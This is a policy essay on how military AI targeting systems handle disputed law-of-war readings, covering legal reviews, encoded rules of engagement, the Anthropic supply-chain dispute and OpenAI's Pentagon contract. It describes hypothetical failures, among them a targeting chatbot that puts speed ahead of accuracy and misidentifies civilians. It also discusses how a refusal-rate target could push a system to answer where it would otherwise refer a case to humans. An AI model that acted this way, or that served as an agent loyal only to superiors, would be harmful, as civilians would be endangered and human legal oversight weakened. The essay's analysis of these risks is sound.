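A government can answer many legal questions before it deploys a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to assess whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. Reviewers can attach conditions that commanders then write into the rules of engagement, according to Kwik's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025). A drone built to hunt tankers might pass its review on condition that it never attacks a commercial convoy. But lawyers still debate whether decision-support software needs such a review, so the system that nominates the bomb-maker as a target might never get one.

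Rules of engagement are a good place to settle questions that will recur throughout a campaign, such as whether troops may attack people who build bombs for a stockpile. A minister can also decide on a whole category of targets, such as oil facilities that only raise money for the enemy. These decisions determine which reading the government will act on, but the authorities still disagree. If the government always chooses its own manual, the contested layer will soon have no cases left in it.

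Suppose 40 of the 45 contested cases that the system detects each day raise one of three familiar questions. Answering those questions in advance would cut the daily referrals from 140 to 100 and the lawyers' work from 35 hours to 25. The reduction is modest because 95 of the remaining 100 referrals are false alarms.

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes how software could apply such decisions. Officers would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as clauses, which the software would check before each act. It would block any engagement outside the clauses or refer it to a named commander. The clauses would also set limits on area, time and target classes, and a weapon that lost contact would have no authority to act beyond them. The time limit is sensible because old decisions are themselves dangerous. The design still needs testing, and it enforces whatever legal reading the officers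 wrote into the clauses.

A decision made in advance can go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a minister decides in spring that troops may not attack people who build bombs to stockpile, partly because the bombs are stored for weeks. By summer, fighters are collecting each bomb within the hour and planting it the same night. A bomb-maker's work may now be part of a specific operation even on the ICRC's reading, but the system still classifies him as a stockpiler. A permission can also go out of date. A minister might allow such attacks, and the group might then force kidnapped electricians to build the bombs. A commander who learned of this might well want to spare them, but under a fixed permission the system would keep nominating them as targets.

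### Repeated assessment during use

In a paper for the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, Kwik proposes that militaries keep reassessing an AI system for as long as they use it. The paper centres on two hypothetical failures. In one, drones kill several civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, confuses the software. In the other, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a targeting chatbot urgently, which leads it to put speed ahead of accuracy and misidentify civilians as targets. Both systems had passed careful testing, and both stay in use for a month before anyone acts.

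Most rules on repeating a legal review require one when the system or its surroundings change, so they would have missed these failures. The US directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires a new senior review of a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. In Kwik's examples, people discovered flaws that had been there from the start.

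Under the proposal, legal reviews would become provisional, and reviewers would collect data from real use and revise their conclusions. In the field, commanders would track civilian harm and share reports with neighbouring units and their superiors. An officer who reads ten reports of mistaken attacks may see a pattern where a platoon that saw only one would probably call it an accident. Kwik expects a revised review to take longer than a month, so commanders would have to restrict the system themselves in the meantime.

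Kwik presents this as best practice, not as an existing legal duty, and accepts that it would be a burden for states with few resources. The practice also depends on information that militaries often don't collect. Research by Hathaway and Khan, which Kwik cites, found that American assessments after strikes are often incomplete and deal mostly with whether the attack achieved its objective.

The proposal would need adapting for legal disagreements. A report on the bomb-maker's death wouldn't show whether the attack was lawful, because people disagree about the law, not about what happened. Reviewers would also have to watch for new judgments and manuals, and count how often each disputed question came up. The directive's list of review triggers covers only some of this. If the Department of Defense broadened its reading of direct participation, a weapon's set of targets might grow enough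 to require a new review, but nothing on the list would clearly apply if a foreign court rejected the American reading.

### The case for the state, and for limits on it

The state has the best claim to choose the rule because it is legally responsible for what its forces do. Voters, legislators and allies can also hold it accountable for the choice, at least in a democracy. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate source of constraints on AI than the values of AI developers, who are a very small part of humanity. Law also has established procedures for resolving disputes about what it means, which ethics lacks. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, worries about private companies making decisions in war that are a state's responsibility, including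 decisions about which safeguards restrain the state.

A state that can unilaterally lift every limit on its military AI can redefine what counts as lawful when it most wants to attack. Human staff provide some protection because they can refuse orders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an aspiring dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and that AI agents loyal only to their superiors would remove that need. They also doubt that punishment afterward would be enough, since legal immunities often protect governments and officials. They would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before a government uses it in such sensitive work.

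These arguments apply to different kinds of limit. Where every authority now forbids an act, such as bombing a working hospital with no military use, there is a good case for a limit that the government can't remove by rewriting its manual. It is much harder to justify taking the decision about the bomb-maker away from the state, because competent lawyers disagree about him in good faith. A legislature could protect the first kind of limit by fixing a list of prohibited acts that only a new statute could change. Allies are less suited to setting such limits because their caveats usually restrict only their own forces. Suppliers may have the technical means to enforce a limit, but they are unelected.

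In the United States, a statute of this kind would raise the question of whether AI agents that rejected a president's interpretation of the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. Presidents usually delegate their interpretive authority to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel.

Congress could reply that it is only deciding what equipment the government may use. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and the president could still order a human officer to carry out the strike. That reply seems fairly strong today, but it would weaken if machines took over so much of the work that no human could do it, because restricting the machines would then restrict the president almost as much as a direct ban.

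Whoever sets the rule also gains unusual power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change the law for every such agent at once, and suggest sending these disputes to a panel of judges randomly chosen from around the country. An official who can edit one credence or target category has similar power over a targeting system, so it would be wise to require a second office's approval for each change.

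### The American directive and the "any lawful use" demand

The public version of the US directive on autonomous weapons still dates from 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, found no public evidence of whether the department had done so. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may be secret.

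The department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. It wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The memorandum requires AI systems to comply with applicable law and government policy. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations describes the earlier quarrel with Anthropic as a dispute over who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. The memorandum gives the government control and leaves the rules on weapons to the updated directive.

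That quarrel began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This meant that suppliers had to give up their own restrictions, whether moral or technical (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*). Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the supply chain risk label followed.

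Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, MeriTalk reports. The government had ended federal use of Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind those measures as slim. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

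On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other power, voting two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, and Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). No later ruling appears to have changed this by early December.

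These cases were about how a government may treat a supplier. They don't establish whose reading of the law of war a military system should follow, and the San Francisco ruling gives suppliers no right to keep their limits in a contract the government doesn't want.

### OpenAI's contract and "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI signed a contract for classified work on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. The terms published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow use for "all lawful purposes", but bar the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This gives limited protection, because the department writes its own policy and the 2023 directive doesn't require a human to approve every attack.

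OpenAI says the contract fixes these policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. But in the published clauses, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control has no date, so a lawyer for the department could argue that it follows whatever policy is in force.

OpenAI also relies on practical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud, where it thinks they can't power fully autonomous weapons, and keeps control of its own safety software. Using that control to block something the military wanted to do may be hard to reconcile with the June memorandum.

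In September, The Intercept published a contract document, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, that described special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected that wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that and said it was not final. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text. The document is therefore good evidence of what the department asked for, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

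The wording of the target matters for the layered design even if the target is only a request. If a contract counted each of the 140 daily referrals as a refusal, the system would have a refusal rate of 14 percent, and the supplier's easiest way to lower it would be to make the system answer instead of asking. A better target would count only refusals of requests that every reading permits. The military has a legitimate complaint about those refusals, and reducing them wouldn't make the system less likely to report a disagreement.

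### Whether any text provides for conflicting readings

No public American text appears to specify what a military AI system should do when legal authorities disagree. The 2023 directive requires human judgment and legal review, the June memorandum requires compliance with "applicable laws", and OpenAI's published terms depend on the word "lawful". None of them identifies whose reading counts or requires anyone to check whether another authority reads the rule differently. The Senate committee's draft law does not require such a check either.

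Australia's policy, as *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it, is somewhat clearer about who decides. An identifiable officer must be accountable for each AI-enabled function, and that officer chooses how humans will control it. A contested case could then be referred to the officer, who would still have to work out how to resolve it.

"Lawful" in an American contract will probably mean lawful under the department's reading of the law. Unless the classified annex or the redacted parts of the contract set a different rule, a system supplied on these terms could nominate the bomb-maker as an ordinary target, and the officer who approved the strike might never learn that the ICRC considers the bomb-maker protected.
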